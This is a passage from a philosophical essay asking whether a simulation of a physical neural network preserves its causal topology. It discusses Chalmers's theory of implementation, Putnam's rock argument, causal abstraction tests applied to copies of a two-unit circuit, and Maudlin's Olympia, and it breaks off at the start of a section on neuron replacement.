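# Does a numerical simulation of a neural network preserve the causal topology of the physical network?

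## What causal topology is and what is claimed for simulations

The causal topology of a system is the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, leaving out what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. A network of neurons has such a pattern. When one neuron fires, it makes some of its neighbours more likely to fire and others less likely, and a complete list of dependencies like that would describe the network without mentioning membranes or salts. (A "neural network", in what follows, is a physical network of neurons and never a machine-learning model.)

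A numerical simulation of the network is a running program that stores numbers for the states of the neurons and updates them by approximating the equations that govern the neurons. David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that a well-designed simulation shares the causal topology of whatever it models. If he is right, any property that depends on the topology alone is present in the machine and not merely represented there, and he thinks that most mental properties depend on it alone. The common objection is that a computer model of a hurricane is not a hurricane and makes nothing wet, so there is no reason to expect a computer model of a mind to be a mind. Chalmers traces the objection to John Searle and Stevan Harnad, among others. Harnad (2012) repeats it in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, using the example of a simulated furnace,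 which can heat only a simulated house.

Chalmers wrote the paper in 1993 but at first published only the part on implementation, which appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 1994. The *Journal of Cognitive Science* published the whole paper, with commentaries, in 2011–12. By then people had been citing it for years, so he left the text unchanged apart from one added footnote and answered the commentators separately in *The Varieties of Computation*.

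### Which properties depend on the pattern alone

Chalmers compares causal topology to the topology of a graph, which depends only on which points connect to which. Causal topology also includes what each part will do next, given what the others are doing now. A system has a different causal topology at each level of detail, or grain. For example, one can divide a brain into regions, neurons, or the channels in each neuron's membrane. Chalmers thinks the relevant grain for a mind is one fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about, and he expects this to be the level of neurons or coarser. So whether a simulation preserves a network's causal topology depends on which grain is meant.

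He calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that keeps the causal topology the same. His list of such changes is generous:

- moving the system to another place;
- stretching, shrinking or distorting it;
- replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, such as a silicon chip for a neuron;
- replacing the links between parts, as when engineers put an electrical link into a telephone exchange where a mechanical one used to be;
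- anything else that leaves the pattern of interaction alone.

Most properties of a system can change while its causal topology stays the same. An aeroplane keeps its causal topology when it lands, but it is no longer flying. If the digestive organs are gradually replaced with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, the system eventually stops breaking down food and releasing energy, so it no longer digests. Replacing the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter can also preserve the topology, but the result is not a tube of toothpaste. Flying depends on height and digestion depends on chemistry, neither of which is part of the topology.

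Chalmers agrees that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. Wind and air are essential to a hurricane, so being one is not an organizational invariant. But he denies that this settles the matter for other properties. A model replicates a property if it is an organizational invariant and only simulates it otherwise, so each property has to be considered separately. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, does produce sums.

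This seems right as a reply to the storm example, mostly because the example can show so little. The simulated storm is dry because it contains no water, and it would be just as dry whether or not the program shared the weather's causal topology, so its dryness isn't evidence either way. Testing the topology would require something like raising the number that stands for air pressure in one cell of the model and checking whether the numbers for wind in the neighbouring cells change as the real wind would. Philosophers call this an intervention, which means setting one part to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes as a result.

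But the reply also depends on the words "well-designed". A program can reproduce a brain's behaviour by looking up each response in an enormous table, but the table's entries don't interact as neurons do. Chalmers needs a simulation with the right internal organization, and he needs that organization to be physical. A program written on paper is a formal object and causes nothing. When a machine runs it, circuits and voltages affect one another, and he expects to find the brain's pattern in these physical interactions. He therefore has to explain what it takes for a machine to have a pattern.

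### What it takes for a machine to have the pattern

The account is a theory of when a physical system implements a computation, meaning that the system's states change as the computation requires. Chalmers begins with a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states, inputs and outputs, and a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. A desk lamp with a push-button can be described this way, since pressing the button turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states (a state map) under which every line of the table is true as a matter of cause and effect. If the lamp is in a physical state that maps to "off" and receives an input that counts as a press, this must reliably cause a state that maps to "on".

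An automaton like this represents the whole state of a system with a single label, which leaves out nearly all the detail in a brain's state. Chalmers therefore uses what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of component states. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next value from the current values of all the components and the inputs. A component often depends on only a few of those values, as a neuron depends mainly on the neurons that connect to it.

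Three lamps in a row, each lit or dark, can form a CSA with three components and two values for each. In this example, a lamp is lit at the next tick if exactly one of the other two is lit now, and dark otherwise. If only the left lamp is lit at the start, then at the next tick it is dark and the other two are lit, and nothing changes after that. The run visits only two of the eight possible states.

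A physical system implements these three lamps when it meets two conditions. First, each component of the CSA must correspond to an independent element of the system, which Chalmers ordinarily takes to mean a distinct physical region. Three people who raise and lower their hands by the rule could serve as the elements. Second, all the transitions must hold, including those for states that never occur. If all three lamps were lit, all three would have to go dark at the next tick, even though they are never all lit on this run. A statement like this, about what a system would have done had some state or input been different, is a counterfactual. A film of the lamps shows the right sequence of states but implements nothing, because painting over a lamp in one frame makes no difference to the next frame. Chalmers similarly argues that a videotape of his life would go through the same sequence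 of states as he did but would not be a cognitive system.

A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) description specifies a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another. Chalmers remarks that a causal topology consists of just these things, so the CSA formalizes the informal notion. On this account, a simulation preserves a network's causal topology at a given grain if the machine running it implements the CSA that describes the network at that grain. One limitation is that a basic CSA has finitely many values and moves in steps, while voltages in a neuron vary smoothly. Chalmers argues that noise in the brain would swamp any difference this makes.

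### Rocks that run programs

Two well-known arguments conclude that, on the usual definitions of implementation, everything implements everything, which would make a theory of implementation useless. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) rebuts the more careful argument, which Hilary Putnam published in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988).

Putnam starts from the premise that an ordinary object such as a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps disturbing it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through one set of states in the first minute, s1, another in the second minute, s2, and so on up to s7. An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, can be mapped onto these sets by letting A correspond to "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B to "s2 or s4 or s6". Under that mapping the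 rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton should. The same method works for any ordinary object and any automaton without inputs, so every ordinary object seems to implement every such automaton. If having a mind consists in implementing the right automaton, rocks would therefore have minds.

Searle gives a simpler version in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. In it, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. A big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

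Chalmers objects to how Putnam's mapping handles transitions between states. If the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that the mapping does not cover, so the step from A to B was an accident of the conditions at the time. And if the automaton has states that the run never visits, Putnam doesn't say what the rock would do in them. His mapping matches only a trace, the record of one run, and leaves out the rest of the automaton's state-transition table. A more obvious objection is that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a real state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on it because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

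Chalmers then repairs the argument on Putnam's behalf by supposing that the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens outside it, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each dial position starts a new sequence, which supplies extra states to stand for the ones the run missed. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs. When automata have inputs, a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. For example, a device that prints zero whatever one types into it would, if given a dial and an input record, implement an automaton that tests each number for primality and then prints zero regardless.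 Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it, and concludes that finite-state automata are the wrong formalism for describing minds.

A CSA, by contrast, imposes constraints that an arbitrary set of states is very unlikely to satisfy. The three lamps have eight possible states, and the rule assigns each state one of eight successors. That allows 8^8 possible tables, about 17 million, and only one is correct. Chalmers calculates the odds for a CSA with 1,000 components, each with 10 possible values. It has 10^1000 possible states, so a system must satisfy at least 10^1000 constraints, each selecting one outcome from at least 10^1000. The chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy them all is below one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). A brain described neuron by neuron has far more than 1,000 components.

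The count alone is not a proof, because it treats the state map as already fixed, while Putnam chooses the map after watching the rock. The requirement that the parts be independent removes that freedom. Suppose we map each of the three lamps to a region of a rock, and each region has its own clock. The left region will then step from one state to the next whatever the other two regions are doing. But the left lamp's next state has to depend on the other two lamps, so the map fails once we combine the left region's present state with different states of its neighbours. To avoid this, every region would have to record the complete state of all three regions at every tick. Chalmers calculates that the record in each region would triple in length with each step, and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. With as many components as a brain needs, the system would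 outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Neither a rock nor a wall therefore implements the network.

Part of the worry remains, because the exploding systems are logically possible and the definition as written counts them as implementations. Chalmers thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that the states be causally relevant to one another, but admits he doesn't know how to spell out either suggestion.

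The rule about distinct regions, by contrast, probably excludes too much. Many ordinary computers use virtual memory, which may move the number representing a component from one place to another and track it with a pointer. Under a strict reading of the rule, such a machine does not implement the CSA its programmer intended. Dropping the rule would be worse. One could then define "the left lamp is lit" as the long disjunction of all the total states in which it ought to be lit, and any system that implemented the corresponding finite-state automaton would count as implementing the CSA too. Chalmers wants either a looser kind of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the machine strictly implements a more complicated CSA that stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the simple one, but he doesn't choose between them. This problem matters more for simulations than the rock does,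 because simulations run on the kind of machine that the strict rule handles badly.

Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection is that a physical state counts as a computational state only because some observer assigns it that role, so physics alone can never make anything a computer. Chalmers accepts that a system implements many automata at once and that people choose which one to talk about, but he says that whether it implements a given one is still a matter of fact. He seems to have the stronger argument for the narrower purpose of comparing causal topologies, because the comparison can be made without the word "computation". Somebody has to choose which voltages in a chip will stand for which neurons, but once they have chosen, whether changing one voltage changes another doesn't depend on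 anyone's interpretation.

### Whether the pattern survives and whether a mind depends on it

Chalmers bases his conclusion about minds on two claims. The first is that a machine running a well-designed simulation of a brain has the brain's causal topology, and the second is that mental properties (with some exceptions) depend on causal topology alone. One can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks that experience requires a particular chemistry can grant that the simulation copies every dependence among the neurons, but hold that experience, like digestion, depends on more than causal topology. Someone who accepts the second claim can still doubt that a computer running the simulation has the brain's causal topology. Chalmers calls the theory of implementation the "easy half" of the story, and says that it is plausible but not obvious that minds arise from causal organization.

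We can test, at least in principle, whether a simulation preserves a network's causal topology by identifying the parts of each system, fixing a map between their states, intervening on matching parts, and comparing the effects. We can't use this test to find out whether a mind depends on the topology alone, because two systems with the same fine-grained topology respond alike to every matching intervention, including by giving matching answers to questions about what they feel.

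To argue that the right causal topology is sufficient for a mind, Chalmers divides mental properties into two groups. Following David Armstrong and David Lewis, he takes belief, learning and perception to be defined by their causal roles, so systems with the same topology share them almost by definition. For how an experience feels, which is not defined by a causal role, he relies on a thought experiment in which chips replace neurons and the subject's experience supposedly changes without the subject being able to notice. He exempts properties that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge, since a person can stop knowing something because the world has changed. In a footnote added in 2011, he weakens the claim further. The right organization is sufficient for a mind given the laws of nature, but a system with the same organization and no experience would be possible if those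 laws were different. The philosopher Shagrir objects that one physical system may implement several automata at once, each of the kind that is supposed to suffice for a mind. Chalmers accepts that such a system would have more than one mind, while Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the sufficiency claim.

The claim that simulations preserve causal topology is most easily confused with the claim that experience depends on causal topology when counterfactuals are at issue. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This fails as an objection to the claim about simulations, since a trace is not a topology, but it has more force against the claim about experience. Tim Maudlin had raised the difficulty in 1989, in a paper that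 Chalmers discusses in a footnote. Suppose a surgeon blocks a connection in a part of the brain that happens to be idle for the next minute. Some counterfactuals about the brain are now false, so its causal topology has changed. Maudlin suggests that the person's experience during that minute has not changed, and Chalmers says only that the argument needs separate treatment. If Maudlin is right, what a person feels in a given minute does not depend on the entire causal topology. Whether a simulation has that topology would still be an open question, and the brain's topology would still differ before and after the connection was blocked.

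## A two-unit circuit copied in five ways

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) uses a circuit small enough to check by hand to separate copies that only behave alike from copies that also work alike inside. The circuit has two units, x and y, and an input, u, each either 0 or 1. At every tick, x takes the value that y had, and y takes the value of x XOR u. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x, so someone watching from outside never sees y.

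x′ = y
y′ = x XOR u

These two rules fix what happens in all eight possible situations:

| x | y | u | next x | next y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the circuit starts with x at 1 and y at 0, written (1,0), and u stays at 0. The circuit then alternates between (1,0) and (0,1), so x runs 1, 0, 1, 0. If we set y to 1 at the start and change nothing else, the circuit begins in (1,1) and stays there, so x runs 1, 1, 1, 1. Both sequences belong to the circuit's causal topology, even if only the first ever happens.

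This circuit is useful because we can reproduce its outputs in several ways and find out exactly which dependencies each copy keeps. Kanai and Ma don't claim that the circuit feels anything.

### The intervention test

A chip could represent x with one voltage and y with another, with a high voltage counting as 1. There are two ways to work out what should happen if y is set to 1. We can raise y's voltage, let the chip run, and translate the resulting voltages into 0s and 1s. Or we can first translate "raise this voltage" into "set y to 1", then apply the circuit's rules on paper. If the chip has the circuit's causal topology, both methods give 1, 1, 1, 1, and they also agree for every other intervention.

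This is the central idea of causal abstraction, a formal relation between a detailed causal model and a coarser one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the detailed model (the chip), H is the coarser one (the circuit), and i is an intervention on the chip. ω translates interventions and τ translates states. The left side means "intervene, run, then translate" and the right side means "translate, then intervene and run". Geiger and colleagues offer the condition as a more exact version of Chalmers's idea that a machine implements a computation by mirroring the computation's causal structure. In the version they call constructive, each circuit variable has its own group of chip variables, and the groups don't overlap.

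The result depends on which interventions we allow, because a copy can pass when we intervene on states but fail when we intervene on connections. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, fixes a variable at some value. Geiger and colleagues also allow operations that replace the rule for a variable or change which other variables it depends on, such as cutting a connection.

It also depends on the translation. Geiger and colleagues discuss a result by Sutter and colleagues, which implies that if any translation is allowed, however contrived, a machine-learning network that solves a task and meets a few mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task. This is a stronger form of the old worry that even rocks and walls can trivially be said to implement computations. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the permissive definition anyway, and to restrict the translations only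 when the aim is to explain how a system will behave in new situations. That seems too permissive for comparing causal topologies, since a clever enough translation can supply the structure we are looking for. It is safer to fix a simple state map before running the test, which for the chip means one voltage for each unit.

Real chips and neurons are noisy, so in practice the two routes will agree only approximately. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the error for a single intervention, the distance between the two results. One can then take the worst error over all interventions or the average. Suppose a copy of the circuit has one fault, so that (1,1) with u at 1 leads to (1,1) instead of (1,0). If a wrong transition scores 1 and a right one scores 0, the worst-case error is 1 and the average over the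 eight transitions is 1/8. The average makes the copy look much better, and it would be even lower for one fault in a circuit with more states.

Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure for machine-learning networks, copies an internal state from one run into another and checks only whether the output changes as it should. The score can be perfect even when intermediate values are wrong. Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error, which averages over sampled interventions and can compare internal variables as well as outputs. It also disturbs the parts that the state map leaves out, because a correct map should leave out only parts that make no difference.

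They tried more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old microprocessor modelled transistor by transistor. They also made broken versions of each description. In six further experiments designed to hide a fault from ordinary observation, only the Causal Abstraction Error detected every fault. About thirty interventions were enough for most of the systems. But a fault that appears in a fraction p of cases takes about 1/p interventions to find, so a mismatch that affects one state in a million would take about a million, which makes it hard to certify a brain simulation by sampling.

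A small error also doesn't guarantee that the copy keeps a property we care about. Kanai and Ma assume that small changes in a system's organization can make only proportionally small changes in the property, so a close enough copy nearly has it. We don't know whether experience is stable in this way.

### Two registers and some gates

The most direct copy has two registers (one-bit memory cells) and a few logic gates. At each tick, the gates write the old value of y into the x register and the value of x XOR u into the y register. If we set the y register to 1 at the start, x runs 1, 1, 1, 1, as it does in the original circuit. The other interventions on states also give matching results. Each connection has its own wire, so cutting a connection in the circuit corresponds to cutting one wire in the copy. If any copy has the circuit's causal topology, this one does.

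Kanai and Ma use this copy to illustrate a relation that they call intrinsic causal-computational realization. A machine M realizes a system B when there is a one-to-one match between their states, their inputs, the interventions one can make on them and the measurements one can take, such that

h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a), h(ω)).

Here Δ gives the next state, s is the present state, a is an intervention, ω is the input, and h stands for all the translations together. Again, the two sides are two ways of reaching the same result. A similar equation covers anything one might measure along the way, whether in one part or several at once. M must also be a physical system, so a description stored in a file does not qualify. If B's organization includes parts of the body or surroundings, M must include counterparts of those too.

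This mostly adds a restriction on the state map to the intervention test. The states must be the machine's own, which means that physical processes must carry the machine from one state to the next, interventions must change the states in a lawful way, and renaming the variables must leave the pattern unchanged. Ma and Kanai (2026) defend the restriction in a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, with the example of a transistor. Engineers decide whether to call a voltage "1", but the device determines whether that voltage opens a gate. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, instead defines simulation relative to an observer, who supplies the map and decides how large an error to tolerate. The two definitions are compatible, because a machine can simulate a brain for an observer and also realize the brain's organization. Kanai and Ma think the second relation is the one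 that matters for consciousness.

Kanai and Ma prove that if a property depends only on this kind of organization, any machine that realizes a system's organization shares the property. They note that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem makes precise what "the same organization" would have to mean, but it gives no reason to think that experience depends on such organization. Kanai and Ma also acknowledge a gap in the definition, because a machine can have several sets of states of its own at different grains and they have no rule for choosing among them.

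### The same registers with a table of whole states

The next copy keeps the two registers but replaces the gates with a small memory of eight rows, one for each line of the table above. At each tick, the machine looks up the row for the current values of x, y and u and writes that row's two bits into the registers. Kanai and Ma don't discuss this copy, but it shows how much a circuit's causal topology depends on what counts as a part.

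If we set the y register to 1 at the start, the machine reads the row for (1,1) with u at 0, writes (1,1) back, and x runs 1, 1, 1, 1. Any other intervention on the registers or the input also gives the right result, because the memory has a row for every combination. The copy therefore passes the intervention test for states. It also meets Chalmers's two conditions for implementing a CSA, because each unit has its own register and all the transitions hold. Evidently, a lookup table can preserve a causal topology if it has a lasting part for each unit and a row for every combination of states.

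Things are different if the connections count as parts. In the copy made of gates, we can cut the wire from y to x and fix the loose end at 0. This is one change, and its effect is that x is 0 from the next tick onward while y goes on following its rule. To get the same effect by editing the memory, we have to find every row in which y gives x a next value of 1. There are four:

- (0,1) with u at 0 must now lead to (0,0) instead of (1,0);
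- (0,1) with u at 1 must lead to (0,1) instead of (1,1);
- (1,1) with u at 0 must lead to (0,1) instead of (1,1);
- (1,1) with u at 1 must lead to (0,0) instead of (1,0).

The link from y to x is spread over four rows, each of which also stores y's next state.

Fixing or cutting a wire to or from the memory can sometimes remove a single link in the simulated circuit. The machine has to send the value of y to the memory to find the right row, so if we fix that wire at 0, the machine will always use a row in which y is 0. This has the same effect as cutting the link from y to x, but only because y influences nothing except x. If y also fed back into itself, fixing the wire would remove both influences, and removing just one would again take four edits. Cutting the wire that carries results from the memory to x removes every influence on x, and in a larger circuit there may be many. A neuron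 in a brain can have thousands of inputs and thousands of targets, so fixing or cutting one wire would hardly ever remove just one link.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, formalize this difference. In addition to abstractions in which interventions on states have matching results, they define a stronger kind in which each rule of the coarser model corresponds to its own piece of machinery in the detailed one. They give two conditions for this stronger kind. Under the weaker condition, the part that stands for one variable may affect the part that stands for another only through the causes that the coarser model gives for the second variable. The stricter condition also forbids two variables from sharing hidden machinery. In one of their examples, a single hidden part drives two variables that should have separate mechanisms. The states match under every intervention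 and the example meets the weaker condition, but it fails the stricter one. Lorenz and Tull think the weaker condition is appropriate for models without randomness.

The machine with eight rows fails even the weaker condition. The next value of x should depend on y alone, but x and u also help select the row. Only the bits stored in the rows keep them from affecting the next x. If one bit in the row for (1,1) with u at 0 flipped, the next x would depend on x and u as well, whereas cutting a wire in the copy made of gates could never add a new dependence.

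I think this copy has the circuit's causal topology at the grain of the two units, because a causal topology, as we defined it, leaves out how the connections are realised. It doesn't at a finer grain, where each connection is a part that can change by itself. The finer grain is hard to avoid for a network that learns, because learning changes the strengths of particular connections. A copy then has to represent those strengths as part of its state, and a table of whole states would need rows for all their combinations. Even without learning, a table for a network of 300 units with two states each would need 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

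### A new node for every tick

The circuit reuses the same two units at every tick. One can instead lay the run out in space, with nodes x0 and y0 for the start, x1 and y1 for the next tick, and so on. Gates compute each pair of nodes from the previous pair and the input, and nothing overwrites a node. Signals only travel forwards, so the network is feedforward. A run of 1,000 ticks needs 2,002 nodes instead of two units.

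With x0 at 1, y0 at 0 and the input at 0, the values of the x nodes are 1, 0, 1, 0. If we set y0 to 1, they become 1, 1, 1, 1, as in the original circuit. Kanai and Ma point out that the match fails if we hold y at 0 for the whole run instead of setting it once. In the original circuit, the values of x are then 1, 0, 0, 0. In the unfolded network, y0 is already 0, so holding it there leaves the x nodes at 1, 0, 1, 0. To reproduce the original result, we have to hold y0, y1 and y2 at 0 separately. No single part of the unfolded network corresponds to y, and Kanai and Ma conclude that the interventions on the two systems cannot be matched one to one.

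This is less decisive than it looks. Geiger and colleagues assume for simplicity that a causal model has no loops, and they note that it can make sense to unravel a system with loops into one that runs through time. If we do this to the circuit, its variables become "y at the start", "y after one tick" and so on. Holding y at 0 is then a series of interventions in the original circuit too, and the unfolded network matches it node for node. Constructive abstraction would also let us group all the y nodes to stand for y. So the unfolded network passes one reasonable version of the intervention test and fails another, and the versions differ only in whether a part has to persist over time.

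For a network of neurons, I think only things that persist should count as parts. A neuron is a single persisting cell, and an electrode that holds its voltage down affects everything it does from then on. In the unfolded network, interfering with y0 after the gates have used its value has no effect. On this view, unfolding destroys the causal topology, because the original contains a loop through two persisting parts and the unfolded network contains no loop. But this conclusion depends on what we count as a part, and someone who divides the network into parts differently could reject it without being wrong about the wiring.

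In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used such networks in their "unfolding argument" against theories on which consciousness depends on causal structure, such as the presence of feedback loops. For any network with loops, some feedforward network gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any finite period. Experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on outputs, such as what people say or which button they press, so they could not support a theory on which one of the two networks is conscious and the other is not. Doerig and colleagues concluded that causal structure theories are either false or outside the reach of science.

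Kanai and Ma reply that the argument shows only that the two networks behave alike at their inputs and outputs, and that it fails once we compare their mechanisms. The reply is right about causal topology but weaker as an answer to Doerig and colleagues, who already assume that the two networks differ inside. They object that nothing a subject reports could show whether that difference matters to experience. Holding y down and watching what happens reveals that the wiring is different, but no number of such interventions would answer that objection.

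### A table of input histories and a recording

A cruder copy has no registers for x and y. It stores an output for every possible history of inputs from a fixed starting state. Covering all histories of up to twenty ticks takes about two million entries, while the table of whole states needs only eight rows for any number of ticks. The table of histories matches the circuit's outputs for every input sequence of up to twenty ticks.

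Kanai and Ma say that this copy fails because nothing in the table corresponds to setting y to 1 in the circuit. Ma and Kanai make a similar comparison with a Hopfield network, a small network with loops whose units settle into one of several stored patterns. The network returns to its pattern after a slight disturbance to a unit but settles into another pattern after a large enough one. A table that reproduces the network's outputs has internal states of some kind, but disturbing them produces no similar behavior.

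The verdict is probably right in general, but the two-unit circuit is an awkward example. A working table of histories has to keep a record of the inputs so far to look anything up, and that record is enough to reconstruct y. Each new value of y depends on the latest input and the old value of x, which is the value y had one tick before that. So y depends on the starting state and every second input, counting back from the latest, while x depends on the starting state and the remaining inputs. We can therefore flip y without changing x by changing the latest entry in the record.

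For example, suppose the run starts at (1,0) and the first two inputs are 0, so that the circuit is back at (1,0). If we change the second entry in the record from 0 to 1, the table then outputs 1, 1, 1, as the circuit would if someone had set y to 1 at that moment. Kanai and Ma would say that an interpreter invented this state map unless the machine's own organization supports it, and here the organization seems to support it, at least partly.

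The best reasons for excluding the table already came up for the previous two copies. The table has no lasting part for y, because the entries that determine y are different at every tick and grow in number. It also has no separate part for any connection. Moreover, the record divides neatly only because the circuit is so simple. If y fed back into itself, x and y would depend on many of the same entries and would not have separate parts even at a single moment. The same would surely be true of a table of a brain's inputs and outputs.

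A recording of one run stores the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and plays it back. It plays the same sequence if the input changes, so it does not reproduce even the circuit's outward behaviour. Like Chalmers's videotape, it has no part that depends on any other.

### Maudlin's Olympia

The recording lacks counterfactuals. Maudlin's 1989 paper describes a machine, Olympia, that supplies them through backup machinery. On one particular input, Olympia goes through the same states as a computer that is supposed to be conscious, but on a fixed schedule, much as a music box plays a tune. The backup machinery would take over if anything about the input were different, but it never starts on the actual run.

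We can build a small Olympia for the two-unit circuit. A device writes (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) into two registers on a schedule. At each tick a sensor checks that the registers and the input match the schedule. If they don't, the sensor switches on a backup, an ordinary copy of the circuit made of gates, which continues from the present state. If we set y to 1, the sensor trips and x runs 1, 1, 1, 1. The device passes the intervention test for states only with the backup attached. Without it, the device keeps writing 1, 0, 1, 0 to x whatever we do to the registers.

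Maudlin's argument also assumes that what a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period. If nobody interferes, the device goes through the same activity with or without its backup, so on this assumption attaching the backup cannot change what the device experiences. But attaching it does change which computation the device implements, because implementation requires the right counterfactuals. Maudlin concludes that experience cannot depend on computation alone.

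Idle machinery matters to causal topology, so the dispute is about whether it can matter to experience. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, accepts that it can. He argues that an inactive part obeys the same laws of motion as everything else, even when the forces on it cancel out, and that this gives it real if-then properties. This is true of Olympia's backup too, so Mallah has to accept that connecting a machine that never runs might make the difference between experience and none. He thinks a computationalist should accept this, and appeals to the opposing intuition that if-then relationships are just the kind of thing consciousness would depend on.

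Others reply that Olympia doesn't do what the original computer does. Eric Barnes argued in 1991 that we have to look at the causal history of the activity. In the original, each state causes the next, while in Olympia the schedule causes each state. Colin Klein proposed in 2008 that implementation depends on the dispositions of the active parts. On his account, a machine can run a program for some inputs without being able to run it for all of them, so it doesn't need extra machinery for the other inputs.

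Kanai and Ma consider their reply close to both. They require that the part that carries a counterfactual also be active in producing the present state. In the copy made of gates, the y register carries the counterfactual "what if y had been 1?", and the machine reads and rewrites that register at every tick. In Olympia the corresponding part is the backup, which does nothing. Olympia therefore fails to realize the original with or without its backup, so their requirement doesn't imply that adding an idle part produces experience.

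This gives the right result for Olympia, but the requirement looks like an extra assumption. Kanai and Ma say that it follows from their definition of a machine's own states, because an idle part fails the conditions about interventions and renaming. I can't see that it does. The intervention condition requires only that interventions produce systematic changes, and interventions on Olympia's registers do so through the sensor and the backup. The renaming condition has nothing to do with activity.

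The more serious problem is that the verdict changes with the grain. An engineer might build the XOR gate from simpler gates, so that y becomes 1 if "x is 1 and u is 0" or if "u is 1 and x is 0". On the run where u stays at 0, the gates for the second half never output a 1, and we could replace them with a constant 0 without changing anything that happens. But y needs those gates to respond correctly if u were 1 and x were 0. At the grain of single gates, then, Kanai and Ma's own model case contains parts that are idle on this run but needed for a counterfactual. It contains no such parts at the grain of registers, but Olympia seems to pass at that grain too, since its sensor reads both registers at every tick and its schedule rewrites them. The requirement answers Maudlin only at a grain where the copy made of gates passes and Olympia fails, and Kanai and Ma have no rule for selecting one.

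Counting connections as parts also excludes Olympia, even without a condition on activity. If we cut the wire from y to x in the backup, the schedule still plays 1, 0, 1, 0, whereas the original circuit with that link cut would give 1, 0, 0, 0. But Maudlin could add sensors that check the backup's wires and switch control to the backup whenever one is broken. Each new kind of intervention would require more sensors and idle machinery, and he could apparently keep adding them.

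Klein's approach does better, and a case from Mallah helps show why. Mallah imagines a normal computer in a "straightjacket", a monitor that would force it back onto a fixed sequence of states if it ever strayed. If we set y to 1 in a copy of the circuit with this monitor, the monitor sets it back to 0, so the whole system has the wrong counterfactuals. But on the actual run the monitor never acts, and the circuit inside is physically the same as an ordinary one. Mallah solves this by leaving the monitor out of the mapped system and treating what it does as an input.

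We can test all these machines in the same way, by removing the parts that stay idle during the run and checking how the rest would respond. The straitjacketed circuit without its monitor is just the circuit. The copy made of gates, without the idle half of its XOR gate, still gets six of the eight transitions right, including all four in which u is 0. Olympia without its backup does not respond to its registers at all. This test separates Olympia from the other machines by a wide margin, without requiring every part that a counterfactual depends on to be active during the run.

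But if experience depends only on the dispositions of the active parts, a simulation could lose some of the brain's causal topology and still have everything experience requires.

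## Neurons replaced one at a time by silicon chips

The two-unit circuit had a rule for each part, so we could test a copy by checking whether its parts followed the rules. Nobody has such a complete rule for a living neuron. This is a problem for a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons of a brain with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip does the same local job as the neuron it replaces and keeps that neuron's connections. Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980, which *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Rosa Cao, 2022) quotes. Pylyshyn thought the patient would very probably go on talking exactly as before. Chalmers uses the same procedure to argue that the patient's experience would survive too.

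Replacing parts one at a time should preserve causal topology. In the two-unit circuit, for example, we could replace the part that stands for y with a relay that closes when exactly one of x and u is 1. All eight rows of the circuit's table would stay the same, and they would still be the same if we then replaced x with an equivalent part.

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. What the network does next depends only on the rule each unit follows and on which units connect to which. If the first chip follows its neuron's rule, the network's table stays the same, so the same argument applies to the second replacement and each one after it. After about 86 billion replacements, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, no neurons remain and every dependence is still there. But this assumes that each chip follows its neuron's rule, and we can't say whether a chip does until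 we decide what the rule covers.

### What a chip has to match

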